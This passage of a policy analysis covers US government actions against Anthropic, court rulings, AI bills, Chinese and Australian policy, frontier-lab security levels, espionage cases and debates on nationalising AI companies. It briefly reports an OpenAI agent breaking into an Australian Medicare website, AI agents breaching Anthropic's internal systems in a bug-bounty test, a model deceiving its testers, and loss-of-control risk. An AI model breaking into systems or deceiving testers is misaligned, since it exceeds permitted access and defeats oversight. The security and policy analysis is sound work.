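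The rulings are compatible as readings of two differently worded statutes, and the D.C. Circuit majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower one. But the courts disagreed about why the government acted. Lin concluded that it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that it was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Lin also saw no urgency that could excuse skipping a hearing, whereas the D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had to move quickly and thought a chance to respond afterwards was enough.

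The Pentagon's strongest argument is about reliability. A military that plans an operation around an AI system has to know that the supplier won't object halfway through. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave this too little weight. But the need for reliability is mainly a reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. It doesn't explain why contractors had to cut off Anthropic, or why, according to reports in April, the National Security Agency was starting to use Anthropic's Mythos model despite the supposed risk of sabotage.

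Both rulings remain in effect, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but the wider measures that Lin struck down stay blocked. In October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

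### Speed, proportion and due process

American officials have acted quickly. Lutnick acted three days after the launch of Fable 5, and Hegseth went from ultimatum to formal designation in a week. The courts took much longer. Judge Lin issued her final judgment 176 days after Anthropic received notice of the designation, and the D.C. Circuit issued its own after 205 days. By then, the Pentagon's 180-day deadline for its offices to remove Anthropic's products had passed.

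Judges can suspend an order while they consider it, and Judge Lin blocked parts of the government's campaign in March. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend an order in April. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Very fast AI progress would probably bring more emergencies of this kind, so more orders would take full effect before a court ruled on them.

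There is a reasonable argument for stopping a model first and investigating later. The government can restore access in a day, but it can't undo a cyberattack. If Amazon had found a way to unlock all of Mythos 5's hacking abilities, a shutdown within hours would have been the right decision, and losing a new model for 18 days would have been a minor harm by comparison. But the argument depends on the danger being new. A letter to Anthropic could not stop anyone from using Kimi K2.7, and the people who lost most were probably those using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own systems.

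Lutnick could also have taken milder steps, such as naming the countries that worried him or giving Anthropic a few days to train a filter. He may have tried persuasion, since Politico reported that officials had asked the company to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). But his order reached far beyond the foreign military intelligence services named in the rule he cited. It showed foreign companies and allied governments that an American official could cut them off on a Friday evening. That gives them a reason to prefer Chinese open-weight models, which they can keep on their own computers. Switching to those models would weaken the American lead that the order was supposed to protect.

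Section 3252 at least requires written findings and notice to Congress, and Lin could hold Hegseth to those requirements. Issuing the export letter required much less. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed it and said that none had to. The government had been publicly attacking Anthropic since February. There is no proof that this influenced Lutnick, but when officials act by private letter, without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether they acted for security reasons or out of a grudge. Rival laboratories also can't learn from the letter how to avoid receiving one.

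### Bills before Congress

The pending Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access to technology subject to export rules. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS doesn't yet have this power. Passing it would strengthen the legal basis for another order like Lutnick's without requiring better evidence or a fairer procedure.

Other proposals would regulate models directly. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to put their most advanced models through a Department of Energy evaluation programme before deploying them. Those that didn't would be fined at least $1 million a day. Developers would know in advance what they had to do, but officials would have to test new models as fast as developers produced them.

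In June, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had drafted and been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and outside evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

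Under Anthropic's draft, Lutnick would have had to persuade a judge that the Amazon report revealed an imminent catastrophe. He would probably have failed, and the June shutdown would not have happened. But the draft might also protect a dangerous model, because the most serious risks from AI are hard to prove before something goes wrong. A law could instead let a judge allow a short pause on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. The government could then act almost as quickly as it did with Lutnick's letter, and a company could contest the order within days.

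None of these bills is likely to become law soon. A new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse.

### China and Australia

The Chinese government can block a model's release. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to register services that could influence public opinion and put them through a security assessment. The rules are mostly about political content, but officials could also use them to delay a launch for other reasons.

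China also restricts exports of AI technology. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports, which gave it a say in any sale. In January 2026, its commerce ministry announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, a developer of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Such controls have little effect on models whose weights Chinese companies publish, but matter more for unpublished methods and the people who know them.

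Governments can also restrict AI experts' travel. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2025 that Chinese officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The same month, The Information reported that some employees of the AI company DeepSeek had handed over their passports. Chinese law allows officials to stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security, and Chinese courts, which answer to the Communist Party, are unlikely to overrule those officials. The American government can revoke a citizen's passport on security grounds, but the citizen can challenge the decision before an independent judge. Lutnick's letter instead restricted foreigners' access to a technology.

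Australia has no frontier laboratory to control, and it began making rules only after a security breach. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI did not tell the government until September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) cites emails and texts showing delays among officials in Canberra as well.

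On 10 November Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish its findings. The review recommended that the government "consider" making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time, and that it look at options for a new criminal offence of failing to prevent harm (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). The government also plans an AI safety regulator (ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026)) and "significant penalties" (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

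A reporting deadline would address the worst part of the Medicare case, which was that Australia didn't know about the breach for about three months. The deadline would be harder to enforce against a company across the Pacific than against a local one, but Australia has some leverage because AI companies want its customers and its approval for new data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026), the new laws may start in 2027, which would be at least half a year after the breach. That is much slower than Lutnick's letter, but companies will be able to read the rules before they have to obey them.

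## How would governments tighten security around AI development?

A licence rule like the one in Lutnick's letter controls who may use a model, but it doesn't stop a spy from copying the model or a researcher from describing a new training method to a friend at another company. A government that expected AI to upset the balance of power would want to prevent both. It would mostly use tools familiar from nuclear weapons work, such as vetting, guards, isolated networks and limits on publication. How well these tools would work depends on what could be stolen.

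### A file and a set of ideas

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they are extremely valuable and comparatively easy to guard. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but a thief with the weights could have run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and most people who work with the model never need to read the file. A laboratory can therefore keep every copy on a few servers, let staff use the model only through a restricted interface, and limit how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file would take 23 days to get out. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits incredibly useful, while others thought they would be ineffective and hinder legitimate use.

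*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that research methods are much harder to protect because they exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of the best are very short. The key idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through one overheard phone call.

From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, stealing two years' worth of methods would be as useful as having eight times as many chips, which would matter a great deal to a country under chip export controls. Although a stolen model is useful immediately, a thief with the necessary chips, data and engineers can use a stolen method to improve every model it trains afterwards.

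Some methods don't stay secret for long even without theft. OpenAI unveiled its first reasoning model in September 2024 and hid the model's raw reasoning from users. Four months later, DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it. A subtle training trick that leaves no trace in a model's answers could stay secret for years.

### Why the timing of a theft matters

Progress normally makes a stolen model outdated within a year or so. But a model stolen at the start of an intelligence explosion could do AI research itself. A thief with enough chips could run thousands of copies to develop a successor, and the copies could probably work out many of the methods used to create them. A model stolen a year earlier couldn't do this research, and a thief who waited too long might find that the victim had used its lead to secure everything.

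*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), an investigation by the consultancy Gladstone AI, reports that, according to national security professionals, China might notice an American laboratory getting close to superintelligence, copy what it needed, and then quietly sabotage the laboratory while Chinese companies finished the work. China would need spies who could recognise when the laboratory was close enough, which even the laboratory might miss, and enough chips to finish quickly.

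### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five levels of security by the strongest attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to research methods using advice from 20 experts, most of it gathered at a workshop in May 2025. Each level includes the measures from all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures for weights | Typical extra measures for methods |
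| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Multi-factor login, access logs | Software that detects intruders |
| 2 | A professional hacker with several weeks and $10,000 | Weights on servers only, outside security reviews | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Few people with access, sweeps for hidden devices | Formal compartments, no personal devices |
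| 4 | A state's routine operation, with 100 specialists, a year and $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of protection | Travel rules, review of publications, shielded rooms |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 specialists, several years and $1 billion | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers | Cleared staff, no remote work, living quarters on site |

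The experts mostly agreed about the first two levels and disagreed widely about the top two. Some thought level 3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND wrote in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force is now trying to turn level 5 into a standard that companies can adopt, according to the newsletter article *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

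### Where the laboratories stand

No leading laboratory publishes an independent rating of its security. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which falls short of level 2. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, but it said the new protections were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. The leading laboratories are therefore probably around level 2 or 3, and there is no good public evidence that any has reached level 4.

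Harris and Harris are more pessimistic, concluding that every American frontier laboratory was "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party had access to it. They had spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, and researchers and executives at leading laboratories, and had toured data centres with former special forces soldiers. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher described a running joke that his employer was the leading Chinese AI laboratory, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

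Readers can't check most of this, because many of the interviewees are anonymous and Harris and Harris redacted some passages. People who worry about security are also more likely to talk to investigators. "Penetrated" could mean anything from having one informer in a sales office to having a copy of the weights. China's best public model is about three months behind the best American one, which would be surprising if China regularly obtained the best American weights. But an intelligence agency might keep a stolen model for its own use.

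Some penetration is still very likely. In March 2024 the US Justice Department charged a Google engineer with copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. Competition also discourages companies from spending more on security. One former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that executives probably expected only a minor penalty for bad security, but feared that improving it would make them fall behind.

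### Two incidents in autumn 2026

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI discovered a recording device plugged in behind a television in one of its conference rooms. Prosecutors accuse a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025 of hiding it. The criminal complaint alleges that cameras filmed him near the room about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)). The room itself had no camera until OpenAI installed one, which allegedly recorded him checking behind the television. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data.

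He pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting spoken communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for his wife and son's original one-way tickets out of the country, and a Saudi military officer later booked them another flight. His lawyer replied that the officer was a relative by marriage and the wife had left because of a visa problem, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). The complaint doesn't explain what he might have wanted to do with a recording, so it is unclear whether any government was involved.

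A microphone could capture a discussion of which experiments had worked, though not a file of several terabytes. If the accusation is true, a rule that kept out only Chinese nationals would not have prevented what happened.

Later in October, Cathedral, a start-up founded by former staff of the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic had invited outsiders to look for flaws through a bug-bounty programme. The agents entered through another company's business software and reached meeting notes, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced models, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral argued that ordinary office software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that American companies should treat this as a warning.

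Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations, AI code or any weights. It said Cathedral had first tried and failed for several days to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, breaking the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its access to the minimum, in line with good research practice.

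Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, so both had reasons to slant their accounts. Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

The Slack messages matter most, because staff discuss research methods on Slack. The speed is also worrying. RAND described attackers by their staff and money, but AI agents may let a small team do what once took a large one. If so, laboratories will have to keep improving their security to stay as safe as they are now.

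### What stricter security would involve

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could probably reach security level 3 without changing radically. Levels 4 and 5 would change how researchers live and work, and governments would have to help.

Only a government can grant a security clearance. Investigators look into a person's finances, travel and foreign contacts, and a top-secret clearance often takes more than six months. A government that waited for an intelligence explosion before vetting thousands of researchers would probably finish too late. Vetting also misses some people. Edward Snowden had a clearance when he copied files from the National Security Agency in 2013.

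At level 5, a laboratory would keep its weights on a network with no outside connection, except for models it was selling access to. RAND thought selling access to a model at this level of security would require new technology. Until that exists, a company would have to choose between fully protecting its best model and earning money from it. Level 4 rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. Leading laboratories now rely on AI to write most of their code, so they would need to run their assistants inside the secure area. An assistant with access to all the code could then reveal one team's secrets to another.

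The buildings would need shielding against stray radio signals, soundproof rooms and perhaps places for staff to live. Constructing them and getting official approval could take years. Some of the experts with a background in cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary, while most of those from the intelligence world considered them essential for defending against states.

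The most important way to protect methods is to divide the research into compartments, so that no employee knows everything. At level 5, nobody could work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. This would slow research, because researchers often solve problems by combining ideas from different areas. At Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, General Groves wanted strict compartments, but Oppenheimer held a weekly meeting where scientists from across the laboratory discussed one another's problems.

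Automation could make it easier to compartmentalize AI research. If AI did most of the work, fewer people would need to know the details, but that would also leave fewer people able to notice if something was going wrong.

Limits on publication would harm other researchers more than the laboratory itself. At level 4, a company would review its employees' papers and social media posts before publication. Google published the paper introducing the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. A reviewer looking for valuable secrets might well have blocked the paper.

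### Excluding foreign staff

Harris and Harris warn that "a large fraction" of researchers at American frontier laboratories are Chinese nationals, and that China uses people's family and financial ties to recruit informants. They note that China puts the same pressure on American citizens. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that about 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States, based on a sample of researchers with papers at a major 2022 conference. These figures don't show citizenship, and frontier laboratories may differ from the wider field. But only American citizens can normally get a full security clearance, so a rule requiring one would exclude many of the people who do the work.

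As a rough estimate, losing 38 percent of researchers would slow research by about 23 percent in the model with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power (0.62^0.55 = 0.77). A rival that kept up the old pace would close a three-month gap in about 13 months, or sooner if it hired some of the people who had left. The slowdown would shrink as AI took over more of the research.

The United States has before made the mistake of shutting a foreign scientist out of sensitive work. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected he was a communist. In 1955 he left for China, where he led its missile programme.

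Nationality is also a poor guide to loyalty. Theodore Hall, who passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, was born in New York. Many of the project's best physicists were refugees from countries at war with the United States. A government could instead vet people individually and bar foreign staff only from the most sensitive compartments. That would take longer than a blanket ban like Lutnick's, which briefly covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, but it would drive away fewer researchers.

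### What secrecy would hide

Good security could protect the leading laboratory's lead from theft, and the laboratory could use the extra time for safety work. But security rules can also keep information from people who need it to prevent an accident. During the Second World War, the physicist Emilio Segrè found that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing enriched uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. The army had not told them enough about the material to recognise the danger. Los Alamos sent Richard Feynman, who insisted that the workers had to understand how the material behaved to handle it safely.

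Secrecy could cause similar problems in AI. One team might see a model deceive its testers while another team, in a different compartment, prepared to give the same model more freedom. OpenAI took about three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach even without secrecy laws, and such laws would make it easier for companies to stay silent. Secretive companies can also leave governments uninformed. A former researcher told Harris and Harris that laboratories try to crack down on technical staff suspected of talking to the government. Harris and Harris suggest that Beijing may sometimes know more about OpenAI's latest advances than Washington does. Whistleblower protection can be part of good security, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at level 2.

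Outside safety researchers would also lose access to the most capable models. They could still study open-weight models, but those are months behind and may not have the same dangerous abilities. One compromise is to let vetted researchers work inside AI companies, as Anthropic did with METR. They can examine confidential evidence, but everyone else has to trust their judgement.

Greater secrecy may also alarm rivals. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, urging him to build one. Rendall and colleagues see the lack of secrecy in AI as a sign that a race to superintelligence has not begun, so a sudden move to secrecy could look like the start of one. Better security would also leave a frightened rival with fewer ways to catch up. If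 it could no longer steal the leader's model, it might consider sabotage more seriously.

Model weights are the easiest information to handle, since a government can protect them without hiding that a model exists or what it can do. It could also keep a few very valuable methods secret while publishing accident reports, test results and each laboratory's use of computing power. The hardest information to handle would be how fast a laboratory's AI is improving itself. Low figures would reassure rivals and high ones would alarm them, so a government would be tempted to publish only the low ones. Once rivals understood this, they would take an unpublished figure as a sign of rapid improvement.

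## Would a government take over the leading AI companies?

Only a government can grant security clearances or defend a data centre against a foreign attack, so a laboratory that wanted the strictest security would have to involve the government. Some people expect this to end in a takeover, though a state can control a company without owning it. Many proposals called nationalisation involve much less than full ownership.

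### Degrees of control

| Arrangement | What the state gains | What the company keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract | Use of the product on agreed terms | All other decisions, including whether to sell |
| Observers and testing | Early knowledge of what models can do | The decision to train or release a model |
| Minority shareholding | Part of the profits, and votes if the shares carry them | Management |
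| Defence contractor | Power to set specifications, vet staff and limit other buyers | Ownership and profit |
| State-owned plant with a private operator | Ownership of the buildings and the product, and the choice of what to make | Hiring and daily operation, for a fee |
| Outright ownership | Every decision, including whether to stop | Nothing |

By 2026 the American government had reached the first two steps. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*. Anthropic later refused to drop its limits on military use, which showed how little power a contract gives the buyer. Observers learn more than a customer, but they can't stop a release unless a law lets them.

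A shareholding can bring the government money without much control. It also gives officials a financial reason to want the company to grow quickly, which could make them worse regulators.

A president might also gain control without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials and services needed for defence. Reserving the best chips for a government project could in practice ban frontier training everywhere else, though this might not work without approval from Congress or the courts.

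### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

The best-known forecast of a takeover is *IV. The Project*, an essay in Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* series. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. He thought the government could work with the companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the laboratories and cloud companies, and would not have to own them.

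Aschenbrenner thought no government would leave a decisive weapon under the command of a chief executive, who might use it to seize power. He also thought companies could not keep out Chinese spies, and that competition would push them to neglect safety. During an intelligence explosion, someone might have to decide, based on ambiguous evidence, whether to delay a training run by three months while China caught up. He compared this to fighting a war and thought ordinary regulation would be too slow for it.

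He expected officials to react late and then suddenly, as they did to Covid in March 2020, when Congress committed more than a tenth of national income within weeks. A frightening demonstration of what AI could do, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI labs, might prompt them to act.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a Manhattan Project for AGI the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress, as MeriTalk reported. The proposal was milder than its name suggests, since the Commission wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their supplies under defence rules. The Commission offered little evidence that China was racing to build AGI, and two years later Rendall and colleagues still doubted the claim.

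### How the Manhattan Project was organised

The US Army ran the original Manhattan Project from 1942, but companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford for a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman and Union Carbide ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos. The government owned the plants and everything they made, which puts the project on the second-to-last step in the table. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that his version would leave more in private hands.

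In 1942 no company was making money from nuclear fission, so the government had little to take over for the Manhattan Project. It built an industry from nothing and was its only customer. More than 90 percent of the roughly $2 billion it spent went to factories and bomb material. AI companies already have facilities, customers and shareholders. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, more than 30 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

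The atomic project was also a poor model of accountability. Roosevelt's officials told only a handful of congressional leaders about it, and Harry Truman learned almost nothing about it until he became president. Soviet spies had been reporting on it for years by then. Aschenbrenner doesn't want to repeat this, and suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's main officials.

### What had happened by December 2026

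None of the main events in Aschenbrenner's forecast had happened by December 2026, although the forecast still had two years to run. The laboratories were still competing with each other, and Congress had not approved trillions of dollars for a project that would merge them.

In February 2025, US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). That November, an executive order compared the government's new Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The programme gives scientists a shared platform built on the national laboratories' data and supercomputers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all agreed to help but kept control of their own models.

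In June 2026 President Trump said it "would be a beautiful thing" to make the public a partner in AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July (PYMNTS, 2026, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*). Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks opposed government stakes and warned against nationalisation (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). A 5 percent stake would not have given officials the power to stop a training run, even if every company had agreed to Altman's plan.

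In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that at its first meeting the force commissioned a study of AI risks and told Emil Michael, the Pentagon official behind the case against Anthropic, to set up incident reporting. California has proposed going further, with independent monitors in laboratories and emergency shutdowns.

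Aschenbrenner was right that officials would come to treat frontier models as a matter of national security. But the June export order showed that the government could shut down a company's best models with a letter. That power gives it less reason to pay for a takeover and accept the blame for whatever goes wrong. Closer monitoring and contracts with more conditions look more likely by 2028 than state ownership, unless a war or a major accident changes what voters and Congress will accept. Altman said in March that it might be better if AGI were a government project (Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*), but that nationalisation didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory" (Futurism).

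### Does the state need to own what it uses?

Armies depend on steel, electricity and computers, but the United States never had a Manhattan Project for any of them. It buys them on the open market and keeps secret only the last few steps of making a weapon, such as the design of a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because a finished bomb has no other use. If AGI is a general input like electricity, the Pentagon can buy a commercial model and add its own secret data and tools.

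This is a good argument against taking over the whole industry, but a weaker one against taking control of the most capable unreleased models. Anthropic's Mythos could find serious software flaws without any secret military equipment. Unlike electricity, AI may also be able to do the research that improves it, which might turn a small lead into a large one. A government might leave ordinary AI services alone and control only the systems that do this research.

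In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes state control in any form, whether "hard" nationalisation (outright ownership) or "soft" versions such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks both would replace competition with political choices about which companies and technical methods deserve support. In his view, markets reveal what works because many firms can try different things. He would address concerns about AI through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

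Thierer's argument is strongest against permanent ownership. In a short emergency, slower innovation might be worth accepting, and people who fear losing control of AI would welcome it. A central project can also try several methods at once. The Manhattan Project pursued plutonium and three ways of enriching uranium because nobody knew which would work. But its leaders had a fixed goal and could tell when they had reached it, whereas the leaders of a state AI project would have to keep choosing what to build.

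### Would the staff stay?

Aschenbrenner expected researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave. Many could resign instead, since they are rich and other employers want them. Even during the Second World War, General Groves met similar resistance when he planned to put the Los Alamos scientists in uniform. The physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the army settled for a civilian laboratory.

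AI researchers have already put pressure on their employers. Hashim and Irwin report that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, withdrew a $25 million donation to a political group that opposes AI regulation after a backlash from staff. A government that seized a laboratory against its employees' wishes might get the chips and model weights but lose many of the people who knew how to improve them. In the model with a weight of 0.55 on labour, losing four fifths of the researchers would slow research by about 59 percent (0.2^0.55 = 0.41).

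One reply is that AI will soon make the researchers dispensable. Aschenbrenner thought laboratories would have automated most of their staff by the time AI was powerful enough to overthrow a government. Hashim and Irwin report that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says a friend at Anthropic expects AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. That claim is second-hand, but Croxton (2026) also reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts think superintelligence could arrive as early as 2027.

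In August 2026, however, Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's research, and people supervised all of it. A government that took over in 2026 would still have needed most of the staff. A government could instead wait until it needed few of them, but by then an intelligence explosion might be under way. Aschenbrenner himself thought that stepping in so late would be far more chaotic, and that spies would already have stolen the weights.

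### The left-wing case

Some supporters of nationalisation care more about who benefits from AI than about beating China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control, while other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it. He is particularly angry about Anthropic's draft AI bill, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do a billion dollars of damage. He argues that AI's makers have no right to own it if it is as dangerous as they believe, and that they can't be trusted if they are exaggerating the danger to impress investors.

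In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a longer version published in November, Ackerman argues that the owners should get nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The US Constitution makes it very hard to pay the owners nothing, because it requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property. The Washington Examiner's *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* raises the same objection to a milder plan, Senator Bernie Sanders's one-time 50 percent tax on the equity of large AI companies. It estimates that half the equity of the top seven companies is worth around $2.5 trillion.

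Senator Sanders asks in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* who will own and control the future that AI creates. Other socialists think that public ownership would not help. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that employers want AI to replace skilled work with cheaper, less skilled work, and that this would continue under public ownership. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose waiting for the companies to fail and then turning them into national laboratories under democratic control. Taking over failed companies would be much cheaper, but Anthropic's stock market debut suggests that they won't fail soon.

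Ackerman also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state. Nationalisation would give that state the whole technology, and for now President Trump's officials would run it. Ackerman's plan therefore depends on the left winning power first.

### The Manhattan trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. It accepts the assumptions of the race's supporters that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

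If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear deterrent, China would have good reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. The project would also be extremely dangerous to its makers, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat theirs if they lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to catch up or intervene, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, and could end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

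Spying makes the trap harder to escape, because the United States gains no lead if China can steal the project's results, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

If the lead were small, China might think it could still win, which would make it less likely to attack. But Katzke and Futerman point out that such a close race would leave no time for safety work, so the risk of losing control would rise. The lower risk of war also might not last, because an intelligence explosion could suddenly widen a lead of three months.

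Hiding the lead might also prevent an attack, but Katzke and Futerman think that energy use, construction and supply chains would reveal a project of this size. They are probably right about the buildings, but progress inside a known building is much easier to hide. Outsiders learned how fast Anthropic was speeding up only because the company let METR investigate. A rival that saw the buildings but not the progress might underestimate the danger and do nothing, or overestimate it and attack a project that was years from success. Secrecy would also keep out independent safety researchers and leave the public with no say, so although it makes war less certain, it does nothing about the other two dangers.

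Even if China had not yet recognized the importance of superintelligence, an American government might race to build it before China did. Katzke and Futerman miss this possibility when they say the United States would have no reason to race in that case. If Rendall and colleagues are right that China isn't racing yet, the present situation is close to the one they describe. But the American plan would depend on the Chinese government not noticing that the world's largest AI companies had merged under government control.

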